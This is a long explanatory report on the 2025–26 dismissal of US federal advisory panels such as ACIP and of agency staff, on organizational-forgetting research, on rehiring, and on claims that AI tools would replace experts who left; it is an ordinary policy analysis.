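Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) on 9 June 2025. He said the panel had conflicts of interest and acted as a "rubber stamp" for the drug industry. Two days later he named the first replacements. Choosing members had previously taken about two years and involved a broad call for candidates, letters of recommendation and a steering committee review.

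The new panel weakened the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccination at birth. In January 2026, Kennedy's department cut the number of vaccinations it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without consulting the panel.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the new committee probably violated the legal requirement for balanced membership. The judge, Murphy (2026), found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that six of the 13 members he considered appeared to have no expertise in vaccines and three had too little, although he accepted that many were experts in other fields. The government had relied on the short biographies on the committee's website to defend the members' qualifications. Murphy suspended all 13 appointments,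 three of the panel's votes and the January changes.

The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments, and it may have a good case. The order apparently covered four members whose expertise Murphy had not criticized. At a hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said the order didn't explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

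Within weeks of Murphy's ruling, Kennedy broadened the kinds of expertise that ACIP members could have, according to pharmaphorum's *Kennedy changes vaccine panel charter after legal setback*. The CDC then missed a deadline for public notice, so the charter lapsed and the agency had to re-establish the committee in May. ACIP has not met since December 2025. The CDC asked for nominations on 30 October and has scheduled the next meeting for 24–26 February 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a blog post that urges officials to publish the safety report without waiting for ACIP.

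The gap has begun to affect patients. In August 2026 the government approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna. One man paid $40 for it and said his insurer had refused to cover a vaccine that ACIP had not recommended. If a recommendation comes in January 2027, many insurers may not have to cover the vaccine until January 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*.

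### The EPA's science boards

Officials had replaced whole panels before Kennedy did. *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, by Glasspool Malone and Malone, cites the EPA, where President Biden's administrator removed the members of two boards in 2021. These were the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which reviews limits such as the one for fine particles, and the Science Advisory Board, which advises on the agency's science more broadly. Dismissed advisers sued, arguing that the new boards lacked balance, and lost. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the Biden-era members, and it later began to rebuild both boards.

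Robert Malone is one of the 13 people whose appointments Murphy suspended, so he has a personal stake in the argument. The EPA case suggests that a new administration may dismiss its predecessor's advisers. But Murphy objected mainly to whom Kennedy appointed and how he chose them. And if every administration replaces the boards, their approval of a rule will give the public weaker evidence that the science is sound.

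### The economic statistics committees

The Labor Department ended the Bureau of Labor Statistics' technical committee in February 2025, saying the committee had completed its mission. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* page gives a similar reason for ending 14 committees on 28 February. The Bureau of Economic Analysis lost its panel that day. Three Census Bureau committees also closed. The Census Project's *Trump Administration Officially Disbands Census Advisory Committees* (2025) reports that the formal notice in June cited an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy.

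The labor committee's mission does not seem to have been complete. Susan Houseman, its last chair, says it was advising on how to modernise surveys as response rates fell, and that work is still unfinished. Commerce had set up its 14 committees at its own discretion, so there is little basis for a lawsuit to restore them. Former members of the Census Bureau's scientific committee now run an independent panel that publishes recommendations, but the bureau has no duty to brief it.

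### The Homeland Security panels

On Inauguration Day the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of many of its committees, citing misuse of resources. By October 2025 it had formally ended three committees and left about a dozen empty. It refilled the Homeland Security Advisory Council, whose new members included Rudy Giuliani, a Trump ally and former mayor of New York, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whom the department had removed in January.

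The Cyber Safety Review Board also lost its members, who were federal officials and experts from companies. The board investigated major hacking incidents. In 2024 it found that security failures at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers read officials' email. It was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American phone companies, when its members were dismissed. Biden had created the board by executive order, so no statute required Trump to keep it.

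### The authors of the climate assessment

The National Climate Assessment describes how climate change affects the United States, and a 1990 law requires one at least every four years. In April 2025 the administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers who were writing the next edition and said it was reconsidering the report's scope. Two scientific societies responded with a special collection of research, Eos reports. The collection may preserve some of the science, but the assessment also went through several rounds of public comment and review by federal experts.

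That same month, Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose five researchers who had challenged the scientific consensus on climate change to write their own report. The department did not announce the group, which met in private. Emails that emerged in a lawsuit showed that the department's own reviewers had called findings in the report "misleading". In January 2026 a court ruled for the two advocacy groups that had sued under the advisory committee law. The law can stop an agency from taking a group's advice in secret, but it doesn't force the agency to keep a panel that no statute requires.

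### The case for pruning

The White House says the panels it closed "were found to be redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). Some of the closed panels surely fit that description. In a typical year between 1997 and 2024, governments created 47 committees and closed 39. Carrie Wolinetz, a former health official who valued the panels she worked with, says some become obsolete "vestiges".

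Agencies had recommended keeping almost a third of the panels that closed. The Transportation Department wanted to keep a panel on the danger of lithium batteries in aircraft. The State Department said it could not replicate the work of its council on overseas schools. A committee on long COVID had not yet met because its members had just joined. Agencies had no recorded objection to the other closures, about 110, although an agency under orders to cut may have preferred not to object.

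Closing the panels saves little money. ACIP costs about $1.2 million a year, of which $42,750 pays for members' compensation and travel. If each of the 160 closed panels had cost as much, closing them would save about $190 million a year, or less than $3 of every $100,000 the government spends. The actual savings are probably lower, since many panels cost less than ACIP. One that advised on fruit and vegetables spent $81,000 in its last full year.

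The Energy Department replaced six advisory committees with one. Merging panels can reduce duplication while keeping outside advice, but Juan Meza, a mathematician who sat on one of the six, doubts that a general panel will know each field well enough. The National Institutes of Health closed more than two dozen boards, including many that reviewed grant applications, and moved much of their work to temporary panels. The number of closures therefore overstates how much expert review disappeared. But the advisory committee law does not cover the temporary panels, so they do not have to meet its standards of balance and openness.

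Kennedy dismissed everyone on the vaccine committee, but conflicts of interest justify removing only the advisers who have them. Many committee members must file financial disclosures, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, and these should help an agency identify the people with conflicts. Drug-company ties are also an implausible reason for closing a panel on astrophysics.

Brian Feinstein, who studies outside expert panels at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg Government that conservative presidents often appointed experts who shared their views, as a counterweight to career staff. An administration that distrusts its analysts loses one way of checking them when it closes a panel.

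### Dissent on the public record

Agency staff may not know whether the advice they draw from research will work. Hilary Babcock, who served on a CDC committee on hospital infections, says the agency's officials "don't need help necessarily knowing what the literature shows" but lack experience of working in a hospital. Before it closed, her committee was discussing *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus that spreads between patients. She says the CDC has not been updating its interim guidance on the fungus.

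Outside advisers can also tell an agency not to do something it wants to do. Meza recalls that one committee advised the Energy Department against buying supercomputers, and that the department reluctantly agreed. NASA's astrophysics committee warned the agency not to cut the budget of the Hubble telescope and similar missions before consulting more widely on alternatives. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, who chaired the committee, says NASA sometimes ignored its advice, but members still wanted their view on record. Congress or a court can later use such a record to show that officials knew of a problem.

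An analyst inside the agency can make the same objection but may fear for their job, and managers may keep the objection private. A language model can list objections to a draft in seconds, but the official who asked for them can delete the list, and the model has no reputation to lose if the objections are wrong. An outside adviser usually earns a living elsewhere and has to defend the objection in front of other experts at an open meeting.

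New members may still dissent after a secretary replaces a panel's membership. In December 2025, three of Kennedy's own appointees voted against changing the hepatitis B recommendation, though the change passed 8 to 3. Ending a panel removes this source of dissent, and replacing it may be slow. Glen Staszewski, a law professor at Michigan State University, expects rebuilding the system to take "lots of time and effort" because each new committee has to go through the chartering process.

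## What do experienced staff know that documents and AI tools do not hold?

When an analyst leaves, the agency keeps the reports, the data and, for some years, the email, but it loses whatever the analyst knew and never wrote down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people who ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how well enough for someone else to learn from the explanation.

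Scholars call this tacit knowledge, which *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) defines as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated completely explicitly". An agency that is losing staff can still collect what they know but never wrote down, though knowledge that is hard to put into words is much harder to save.

### Unwritten facts and trained judgment

Some of what analysts know could be written down in a sentence. An economist may know that one state's figures are unreliable before 2010 because the state changed its forms that year. A colleague may remember that the agency dropped an option eight years ago because no company could supply the monitors in time, or know which technician to phone about an odd number. People often don't write such things down because everyone in the office already knows them. Doing so can also be awkward. Few analysts want to say in an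 email that another agency's data are poor, because a journalist or a court might later obtain the email.

Other knowledge is hard to put into words. The EPA scientists who assessed ethylene oxide, for example, had to decide how far to trust the estimates of workers' past exposure. A manual can list the flaws to look for, but it can't specify how much each flaw should count in a new study. People learn to judge that by assessing many studies while an experienced colleague corrects them.

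An agency can recover unwritten facts by asking the person who knows them, if it asks in time. An expert can pass on trained judgment only by working with a successor for a while, perhaps years.

### A model of organizational forgetting

Economists call an organisation's loss of working knowledge organizational forgetting. Their models start from the learning curve, which describes how the labour needed to build each ship or aircraft falls as the builder gains experience. The traditional learning curve assumes that experience never fades. A later version lets some of it disappear in each period:

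K(t) = λ × K(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the organisation's stock of knowledge at the end of year t, and K(t−1) is the stock a year earlier. λ, which is between 0 and 1, is the share of the old stock that survives the year, and q(t) is the experience that staff gain during the year.

In an invented example, an office has 20 analysts who each gain one unit of experience a year, so q is 20. Each year two analysts with average experience leave and two beginners replace them. If nobody forgets anything, the office loses a tenth of its knowledge each year, so λ is 0.9. The stock settles at 200 units, where the yearly loss of 20 units equals the yearly gain.

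Now suppose that a quarter of the staff, five people with average experience, leave on the same day. The stock drops to 150. What happens next depends on whether the office fills their posts, assuming that it replaces ordinary leavers either way:

| Years after the departures | Steady turnover only | Five leave, posts filled at once | Five leave, posts never filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
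| 1 | 200 | 155 | 150 |
| 5 | 200 | 170 | 150 |
| 10 | 200 | 183 | 150 |

With steady turnover, five people also leave every two and a half years, but the office's stock of knowledge doesn't fall, because the others keep learning. After a sudden loss, even an office that hires five beginners the next day needs more than six years to recover half of what it lost, and an office that never fills the posts doesn't recover at all.

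The example understates the loss if the people who leave have more experience than average. Those who left the EPA at the end of December 2025, for instance, had typically served far longer than those who stayed. If the five had held 40% of the office's knowledge, the stock would have fallen to 120, and it would be about 153 after five years with every post filled.

The model also treats knowledge as interchangeable, so, like a headcount, it can't show which subjects have lost their specialists.

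### Estimates from shipyards and aircraft

The best-known estimate of λ comes from American shipyards that built large numbers of Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, compared output across several yards and concluded that knowledge gained through production "depreciates rapidly". Later writers usually quote a retention rate of about 75% a month, which would leave only 3% of the knowledge after a year.

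That result has not held up well. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used original records from the National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to more complicated ships needs more labour for each one, which can look like forgetting in the data. With the better records, the estimated rate of forgetting was much smaller and "may well be zero".

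The evidence from aircraft is stronger, though economists dispute it too. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied the labour hours that went into each L-1011, an airliner Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984, using data from the company. By the 112th plane, Lockheed needed about a sixth of the labour it had needed for the first. The hours per plane then rose again, which the traditional learning curve can't explain.

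Lockheed's output had varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and in lean years the company laid off workers it often couldn't rehire. Union rules also meant that a single vacancy could lead to as many as ten job changes. Benkard found that the pattern fitted a company that kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or about 61% over a year. A strike in 1977 and the costs of speeding up production explained it much less well. However, he could not tell from his data how much of the loss came from people leaving and how much from forgetting.

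Economists with access to manufacturers' own figures have since questioned how much aircraft makers forget. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a comparison of production costs before and after strikes, during which line workers were away but managers kept working on the planes. This comparison helps separate what workers forget from what the company forgets. *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, which uses a firm's internal data, concludes that forgetting is overstated and that studies that omit relevant variables can overestimate it greatly when there is little.

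None of these rates should be applied directly to an analytic office. A factory worker's speed at a task may fade within months, while an economist is unlikely to forget in a month that a dataset is flawed. Factories can also count labour hours, but agencies have no similar measure of whether an assessment is sound. But Benkard noticed that the industries with documented forgetting were labour-intensive, depended on learning by individual workers and had fairly high turnover. Analytic offices have long had the first two traits, and in 2025 they also had high turnover.

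He also found that when Lockheed introduced a somewhat different model of the L-1011, only about 70% of its experience carried over, although the same plants built both models. If analysis is at all similar, a toxicologist who moves from one group of chemicals to another keeps much but not all of their skill. The EPA could therefore have lost some expertise when it reassigned research staff, even where nobody left.

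### Turnover in a public service

Research on ambulance crews comes closer to government work and can separate the effect of staff leaving from the effect of staff forgetting. Local governments in Mississippi run ambulances themselves or contract with hospitals and companies to run them. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used state records of about 613,000 ambulance runs for injured patients between 1991 and 2005 to trace each paramedic's experience. They then measured how long crews took to get patients to hospital from 2001 onwards, adjusting for the injury, the place, the time of day and many other factors.

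Ambulance providers kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, which leaves roughly 25% after a year. The records identified individual paramedics, so David and Brachet could estimate separate rates for those who stayed and those who left. In the estimate with the most controls, a provider retained 77% of the value of its current paramedics' experience each quarter, but only 37% of the value of its former paramedics' experience. After a year, that would leave about 35% for those who stayed and 2% for those who left. Overall, turnover caused about twice as much loss as the fading of individual skills.

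The study suggests that an organisation's routines retain little of what departing staff know. But it looked at paramedics, who work fast and under pressure with little time to consult records, so an analytic office probably retains more. It also measured speed, and a slower assessment can be a better one. The direction of the effect is therefore more likely to apply to analytic offices than its size. GAO's findings on the Pentagon's testing office suggest an effect in the same direction, although GAO did not measure how much worse the testing had become.

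### Building a bomb from documents

Governments have tried to copy one another's nuclear weapon designs, which provides an unusual test of how far documents can replace people. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designers depend so heavily on tacit knowledge that much of this knowledge could disappear if the work stopped for long enough, and a later generation would then partly have to reinvent the bomb.

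"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" draws on the history of the Los Alamos laboratory, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and interviews with nearly fifty current or retired staff of weapons laboratories. By April 1943, physicists understood the basic idea of an atomic bomb well enough for one of them to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Edward Teller recalled that a colleague had advised him not to join Los Alamos because the job would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, and it tested its first bomb more than two years after the lectures.

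Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy at Los Alamos, handed over a description of the bomb with a detailed diagram in June 1945. Even so, MacKenzie writes that the Soviet and British programmes, which both began by trying to reproduce an American design, looked more like reinvention than copying.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the history, because weapons designers have an interest in saying they can't be replaced. MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. They also note that a new programme can draw on skills from civilian nuclear power, and that it helps to know others have succeeded. By the mid-1990s, five countries besides the United States had tested a nuclear bomb.

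An agency that loses a team of specialists is in a similar position. It can usually rebuild the team, and universities or companies may have people with some of the skills. But the old reports alone won't be enough, and rebuilding may take years. The comparison with building a bomb may overstate the problem for analysts, because a bomb also requires manual and engineering skills that economists don't need. On the other hand, weapons designers could find out how good their judgment was by testing their work, and analysts seldom get such clear feedback.

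### Searching agency records with AI

A tool that searches old records could help an office that has lost its longest-serving people. David and Brachet point out that poor records can make forgetting worse, because remaining staff have nothing to refresh their memories with and newcomers can't learn from past work.

A typical AI search system splits an agency's documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts a user's question in the same way and finds the closest passages, and a language model writes an answer based on them. A new analyst can therefore search more documents than any colleague could remember, and can find a memo from 2014 without knowing which words its author used or even that the memo exists.

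Suppose an analyst asks an AI tool why an agency rejected an option in 2014, and the memo on the decision gives cost as the reason. The official who made the decision may have been more worried about a senator's objections, and may have mentioned them only in conversation. The tool would then summarise the memo accurately and still give the wrong reason, while a colleague who was there would know the right one. If the tool finds no record of the option, the analyst would also need that colleague to learn whether nobody considered it or nobody wrote about it.

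Agency records have gaps. Many agencies keep senior officials' email permanently but may delete most other employees' email after seven years, and analysts are rarely senior enough for theirs to be kept. Phone calls usually leave no record of what people said. A search can also return an early draft instead of the correction that replaced it, unless someone has marked the draft as out of date.

Exit interviews can fill some of these gaps. They work best for facts that fit in a sentence, such as which figures to distrust and whom to call. They work less well when the interviewer doesn't know what to ask, or when the expert would need to see a particular problem to remember the important point. AI could read an analyst's old drafts and suggest questions, such as why the analyst gave a study less weight in the final version. Agencies could have used some of the paid months under the deferred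 resignation program to interview departing staff and train their successors.

AI can acquire some knowledge that people can't put into words. The problem Polanyi observed was a serious obstacle to automation when programmers had to write out every rule. Current systems learn from examples instead, which is how software came to recognise faces even though nobody can fully explain how people do it. In principle, a model could learn to weigh health studies in the same way.

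An AI model would need thousands of examples of good judgment to learn it. Published assessments show which studies the analysts relied on, but often contain much less about the doubts they discussed and dismissed. There is also seldom a clear result to check an assessment against, so a model trained on past assessments would learn what analysts decided, including their mistakes, but not whether they were right.

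To evaluate an AI memory tool fairly, an agency could ask departing specialists to write down 100 questions that came up in their work, along with the answers, and then put the questions to the tool. For each wrong answer, a reviewer would check whether the information was in the agency's records. Better software might fix the problem if it was, but no search tool could find information that was missing from them. A test that takes its questions from the documents would not detect this missing information, and could give a tool a high score even if the agency's most useful knowledge was never on file.

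### Obsolete habits

Some of the memory that agencies lost was probably not worth keeping. An analyst may oppose an option because it failed 15 years ago, when the law was different or computers were too slow. David and Brachet note that departures do less harm when technology has changed, because the old skills have lost value. Long experience can also make an organisation reluctant to improve. Aircraft executives told Benkard that even changes meant to raise efficiency could slow production by disrupting workers' routines, so companies kept their existing processes for as long as they could. New staff are more likely to question an office's practices, some of which have no good justification.

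This is a good argument for some turnover and for bringing in outsiders. It is a weaker defence of the 2025 departures, because the resignation offers did not target people whose knowledge was out of date.

Obsolete practices also survive in manuals, forms and software, which remain after staff leave. An experienced analyst may know that a section of the manual no longer applies and ignore it. If that analyst leaves without telling anyone, a successor may follow the manual, and an AI tool that searches it may recommend the outdated method to everyone who asks.

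## Have the dismissed experts come back?

Some have come back, but there doesn't seem to be a government-wide count of how many. The roughly 127,000 hires that GAO counted in 2025 include newcomers as well as former employees. That count probably leaves out people whose dismissal an agency cancelled within days, because they never formally left. OPM's public records don't include names, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular person left and returned. The evidence comes from individual agencies, and most of it shows how many people they invited back, not how many accepted.

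Former employees can return in five ways. A court can order an agency to reinstate them, or the agency can rescind their dismissals itself. Someone who accepted deferred resignation can withdraw from the agreement if the agency allows it. An agency can also advertise a vacancy and hire a former employee, but the job often goes to a newcomer. Or it can pay a former employee as a contractor, as NASA did with the dismissed atomic physicists, though nobody seems to count those contracts.

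### Reinstatement by court order

In March 2025, agencies told a federal court in Maryland that they had dismissed roughly 25,000 probationary employees and were reinstating most of them. Agencies put many on paid leave instead of returning them to work, and higher courts suspended the reinstatement orders within weeks. Still, GAO's figures for all of 2025 include only 6,697 dismissals during probation. The two counts cover slightly different agencies, but the gap suggests that agencies reversed most of these dismissals, at least formally.

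Some people returned only briefly. Brier Ryver, a wildlife refuge ranger, lost her job, got it back in March 2025 and lost it again in May, according to PureSource News. Many others probably resigned. Federal News Network's *Federal workforce losses had steeper impact on probationary employees* (2026) reports GAO's finding that about 41,500 probationary employees left voluntarily in 2025, nearly 79% of all who left.

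The September 2025 ruling against OPM did not bring people back either. The judge declined to order reinstatement because he thought the Supreme Court might overrule him, and noted that most of the employees had "moved on". A group of former probationary employees disputes that. Its survey, introduced in 27 UNIHTED's *Intro To The Probationary Project* (2026), found that one in five respondents was still unemployed at the end of January 2026 and only about 11% had found another federal job. People who were still struggling may have been more likely to answer, but the survey suggests some of those dismissed were still available to rehire.

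### Dismissals that agencies reversed

| Staff | Dismissed | Called back |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security staff | About 300, February 2025 | Almost all, starting within days |
| Bird flu staff at the Agriculture Department | "Several", February 2025 | The department tried to recall them within days |
| Disease control staff at the CDC | About 2,400, April 2025 | About 460, June 2025 |
| CDC, during the shutdown | About 1,300, October 2025 | About 700, within about a day |
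| Public Buildings Service | At least 392, during 2025 | 392, September 2025 |

None of these agencies seems to have published how many people accepted, but later figures give a rough minimum for the nuclear staff, who worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (Flatoff, 2025) reports that the decision to take almost all of them back followed sharp criticism from experts, members of Congress and the public. *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a blog post about a GAO audit, says that only 45 of the agency's 669 departures since fiscal 2023 were involuntary. At least 255 or so of the 300 must therefore have kept their jobs or later left by choice.

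While the CDC's childhood lead poisoning team was off work, the agency turned down a request from Milwaukee for help with lead in its schools. The CDC recalled the team, along with other staff, in June 2025. The recall may have restored the agency's expertise, but it came too late for Milwaukee's request.

The National Weather Service relied more on new hiring. It lost more than 500 people in the first half of 2025, and in August it received permission to hire about 450. Filling those posts would help keep forecast offices open but wouldn't bring back the experience of the forecasters who had retired.

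### Back at the tax agency, in different jobs

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) dismissed about 7,000 probationary employees in February 2025 and reinstated most of them after court orders. The Treasury's inspector general found that the IRS had not correctly identified all the mission-critical employees it should have exempted. The IRS later tried to rehire a small number of people it had dismissed by mistake, according to a text reproduced in The Jackpot's *IRS Terminated Probationary Employees Without Following Internal Procedures and Considering Individual Performance*.

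Officials in the IRS's research and statistics unit told GAO that the agency had rehired some of its dismissed AI specialists by September 2025, while others had found jobs elsewhere. But the unit had lost so many other people that it moved many of the returning specialists, and others who had never left, to different work. The officials gave no figures. A headcount would include all of these specialists, even though there might still be nobody doing their old work.

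The dismissals were a small part of the IRS's staff losses. More than 26,000 people left the agency in 2025, over 17,000 of them through deferred resignation or early retirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *GAO Finds IRS Could Improve Staffing, ERC Administration* (2026). The IRS cancelled some resignation agreements to bring people back, but it could not easily replace senior technology staff, so junior staff took over their tasks.

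The Labor Department also brought back some people who had agreed to resign, according to an AP story on TribLive. Allwork.Space, a workplace news site, puts the number in the hundreds. Bringing people back this way works best in the months before their resignations take effect, while they are still on the payroll and may not yet have taken another job.

### Nuclear security after the recall

The NNSA recalled most of the staff it had dismissed, but it still shrank because other people left and it hired few replacements. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, reports that the agency's federal workforce peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal 2025 and had fallen by 236, or 11.9%, by the second quarter of fiscal 2026. The agency had gained a net 129 employees in the preceding years, 107 fewer than it then lost.

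National security jobs were exempt from the hiring freeze, yet the agency hired only 35 people in the year after January 2025, while 256 left. Of those who left, 112 had taken deferred resignation, and 84 of them retired. The number of people in mission-critical occupations, such as nuclear engineers and contract specialists, fell by 13.6%, slightly more than the workforce as a whole.

In 2025 a spokesperson said the reductions "remain manageable", according to USA TODAY's *Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*. Officials have since told GAO that they had to scale back some oversight, including oversight of nuclear material security. One field office lost about 40% of the staff who oversee security. These employees check the work of about 70,000 contractors, so the agency has lost some of its own ability to judge that work, even if the work itself hasn't changed.

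The agency was short of people before 2025. GAO reported in 2024 that the agency's planned budget requests were about 200 positions below the level a 2020 study had recommended. In April 2026 the agency's head told Congress that he planned to hire about 100 federal employees (Salem 2026, *NNSA Williams*). That would replace fewer than half of the 236 and leave the agency well short of the level the study recommended.

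### Rebuilding plans for 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages many of the government's buildings through its Public Buildings Service. The service shrank from almost 5,700 people in September 2024 to just over 3,100 in November 2025, according to GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2026). The service had rescinded 392 layoff notices two months before the November count, so that count should include most of the people who accepted the rescission.

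In spring 2026 the service told staff that it wanted to hire 400 people over six months. In August it announced 142 vacancies, and an official said GSA had approved a few hundred openings, some for internal promotions, according to Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026). If all 400 hires came from outside and nobody else left, the service would regain about 16% of the staff it lost. It may not want to regain many more, since GSA still planned to reduce its total headcount, according to The Jackpot's *After DOGE-era Cuts, GSA Resumes Hiring, Scrutinizes In-office Attendance for Employees*.

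Most of these jobs are for construction managers, leasing specialists and building managers. The Education Department's research arm, which includes the education statistics centre, is an example closer to analytic work. It lost 170 of its 192 staff between January 2025 and January 2026. It hired at least nine statisticians and research analysts between September 2025 and May 2026, and assigned seven of them to the main national test of pupils, as Higher Ed Dive reports in *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says*. It has since advertised 12 more jobs. Assigning new staff to the test seems a sensible way to protect the research arm's best-known product, but it does little for the studies that have stopped.

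The Energy Department's office for cleaning up nuclear waste planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal 2026, after losing 409 the year before. By March 2026 it was reassessing how many staff it needed, and GAO notes that a lower estimate would eliminate some of the vacancies. The vacancy rate could therefore fall simply because the office had lowered its target.

### Who is least likely to return

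Retirees have the least reason to come back. They already have a pension, and if they return, the government usually subtracts it from their pay unless their agency obtains a waiver. People who took a cash payment to leave, which some agencies offered alongside deferred resignation, generally have to repay it if they return to federal employment within five years.

People with good outside offers are also hard to rehire, especially if they no longer trust the government as an employer. A former Public Buildings Service employee who had received a layoff notice told Government Executive that he had found a "great new job" and would never return under this administration. Recalls therefore tend to bring back people who are early in their careers or have few other options, although some experts will return because they believe in the work.

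A restored headcount can hide a loss of experience if an office has replaced retired experts with beginners. The new staff will learn, but in some jobs that takes years. At the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state, someone who has worked there for two to five years can still count as a new hire, and some project directors need up to ten years to qualify, according to Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*. The Energy Department has meanwhile moved some of its employees' tasks to site contractors, which keeps the work going but gives more of it to the companies that federal staff are supposed to check.

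OPM's director, Scott Kupor, hopes to rebuild partly by recruiting college graduates and others early in their careers. That could correct the federal workforce's long-standing shortage of young people. But in 2025 probationary employees, many of them early in their careers, left at a higher rate than other staff (19% compared with 15%), so some of the recruits will replace people agencies had just trained.

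### Corrected errors, or cuts made blind

Kupor told The Washington Post in March 2026 that the government probably had "some skills that we now need to hire back". He said that in any restructuring, "sometimes you over-restructure, sometimes you under-restructure" (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk has similarly told his engineers that if they don't end up restoring at least a tenth of what they removed, they didn't remove enough. On this view, rehiring shows that the government noticed and corrected its mistakes, and a reorganisation that led to no rehiring probably cut too little.

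The rule makes sense for machines because an engineer usually learns quickly that a removed part was needed and can put it back. An agency can't always get the same expert back, and it may take years for anyone to notice that a toxicity assessment or a forecast has become worse. The nuclear dismissals were easy to correct because the danger was obvious and members of Congress complained at once, but an obscure statistician's dismissal would attract much less attention.

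Critics see the recalls as evidence that officials did not know what the dismissed employees did. The clearest support for this view comes from the Public Buildings Service, whose officials told GAO that they did no workforce planning before the cuts. In December 2025 they still weren't sure how many more people they needed. A GAO official said the IRS reductions were "not a strategic effort". The Pentagon cut its civilian workforce by about 10%, exceeding its target of 5% to 8%, according to MeriTalk.

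The two readings are compatible, since an agency can correct a mistake that better planning would have prevented, but they differ on whether many mistakes remain uncorrected. The small number of known recalls doesn't settle this. A post may stay empty because nobody needs it, or because the hiring freeze and the limit of one hire for every four departures kept the agency from filling it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, provides some evidence that an agency can manage with fewer people. Its staff fell by 16% between July 2024 and June 2026, but it dismissed only four people, and by spring 2026 it was hiring more than it was losing. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that the commission approved a new type of reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Most of the officials and outside parties GAO interviewed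 were not worried about safety or delays. But GAO said it was too soon to tell whether simpler procedures had made up for the lost staff, and a fast approval doesn't show that the review was as thorough as before.

Investigators would need records from before the dismissals to separate the two readings. If an agency had written down what each post did and which posts it could do without, its later recalls would look like corrections to a plan. If the first description of a post dates from the request to restore it, the agency probably cut without knowing what it was losing. Investigators should also check who noticed each mistake, because an agency that acts only after complaints from Congress or the press will miss errors in work that outsiders rarely see. They could also sample at random the posts that agencies never refilled and find out whether someone else now does the work, the agency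 chose to stop it, or it lapsed without anyone deciding that it should.

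## Were AI tools meant to replace the people who left?

There seems to be no documented case of an analytic team whose work went to a named AI tool, though some officials hoped for something like this. Several officials linked AI to the staff losses of 2025, and critics accused the government of swapping experts for chatbots. Agencies may have left some posts empty because they expected software to do the work. AI replaced people only if officials meant it to do the work of those who left, a usable tool was ready at about the time they left, and the tool could do the same tasks.

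AI could also replace people indirectly, by saving the remaining staff enough time to cover for colleagues who left. Suppose an office has ten analysts who spend 30% of their time on routine tasks, such as formatting tables and summarising meetings, and AI eliminates half of that work:

time saved = 30% × 50% = 15%

The office could then do its old work with 8.5 analysts. If three have left, it is still 1.5 analysts short, and more if staff need time to check the AI's output. The time saved also can't replace the knowledge of a specialist who has left.

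### What officials said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to have come closest to promising that AI would replace the people who left. In May 2025 he defended a proposal to cut the IRS's budget by $2.5 billion, and even some Republicans seemed sceptical, according to Government Executive's *Some Republicans question Trump’s IRS budget cuts* (2025). When Democrats said the cuts would reduce tax collections, Bessent replied that "through smarter IT, through this AI boom", the agency could "enhance collections", though he also said $2 billion had been cut from its technology budget, according to The Star's *Bessent says $2 billion cut from IRS technology budget without disruptions* (2025).

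By March 2025 the IRS had lost 31% of its revenue agents, who carry out audits, according to inspector general figures in CFO Brew's *IRS enforcement could see big cuts in 2027* (2026). Bessent argued that it takes years to train staff for the most complicated audits. He probably meant that recent hires were not yet bringing in much money, but it also means that experienced auditors take years to replace. He named no tool that would do an auditor's job. An IRS official later told GAO that the agency might shelve an AI model that picks tax returns for audit, because it might have too few people left to audit them, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says*.

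OPM's fiscal 2027 budget proposal calls for more AI and newer computer systems to help offset staff reductions, according to MeriTalk's account of GAO's findings. OPM's own description of its plans, *Organizational Framework*, mostly presents AI as a way to improve reporting and service.

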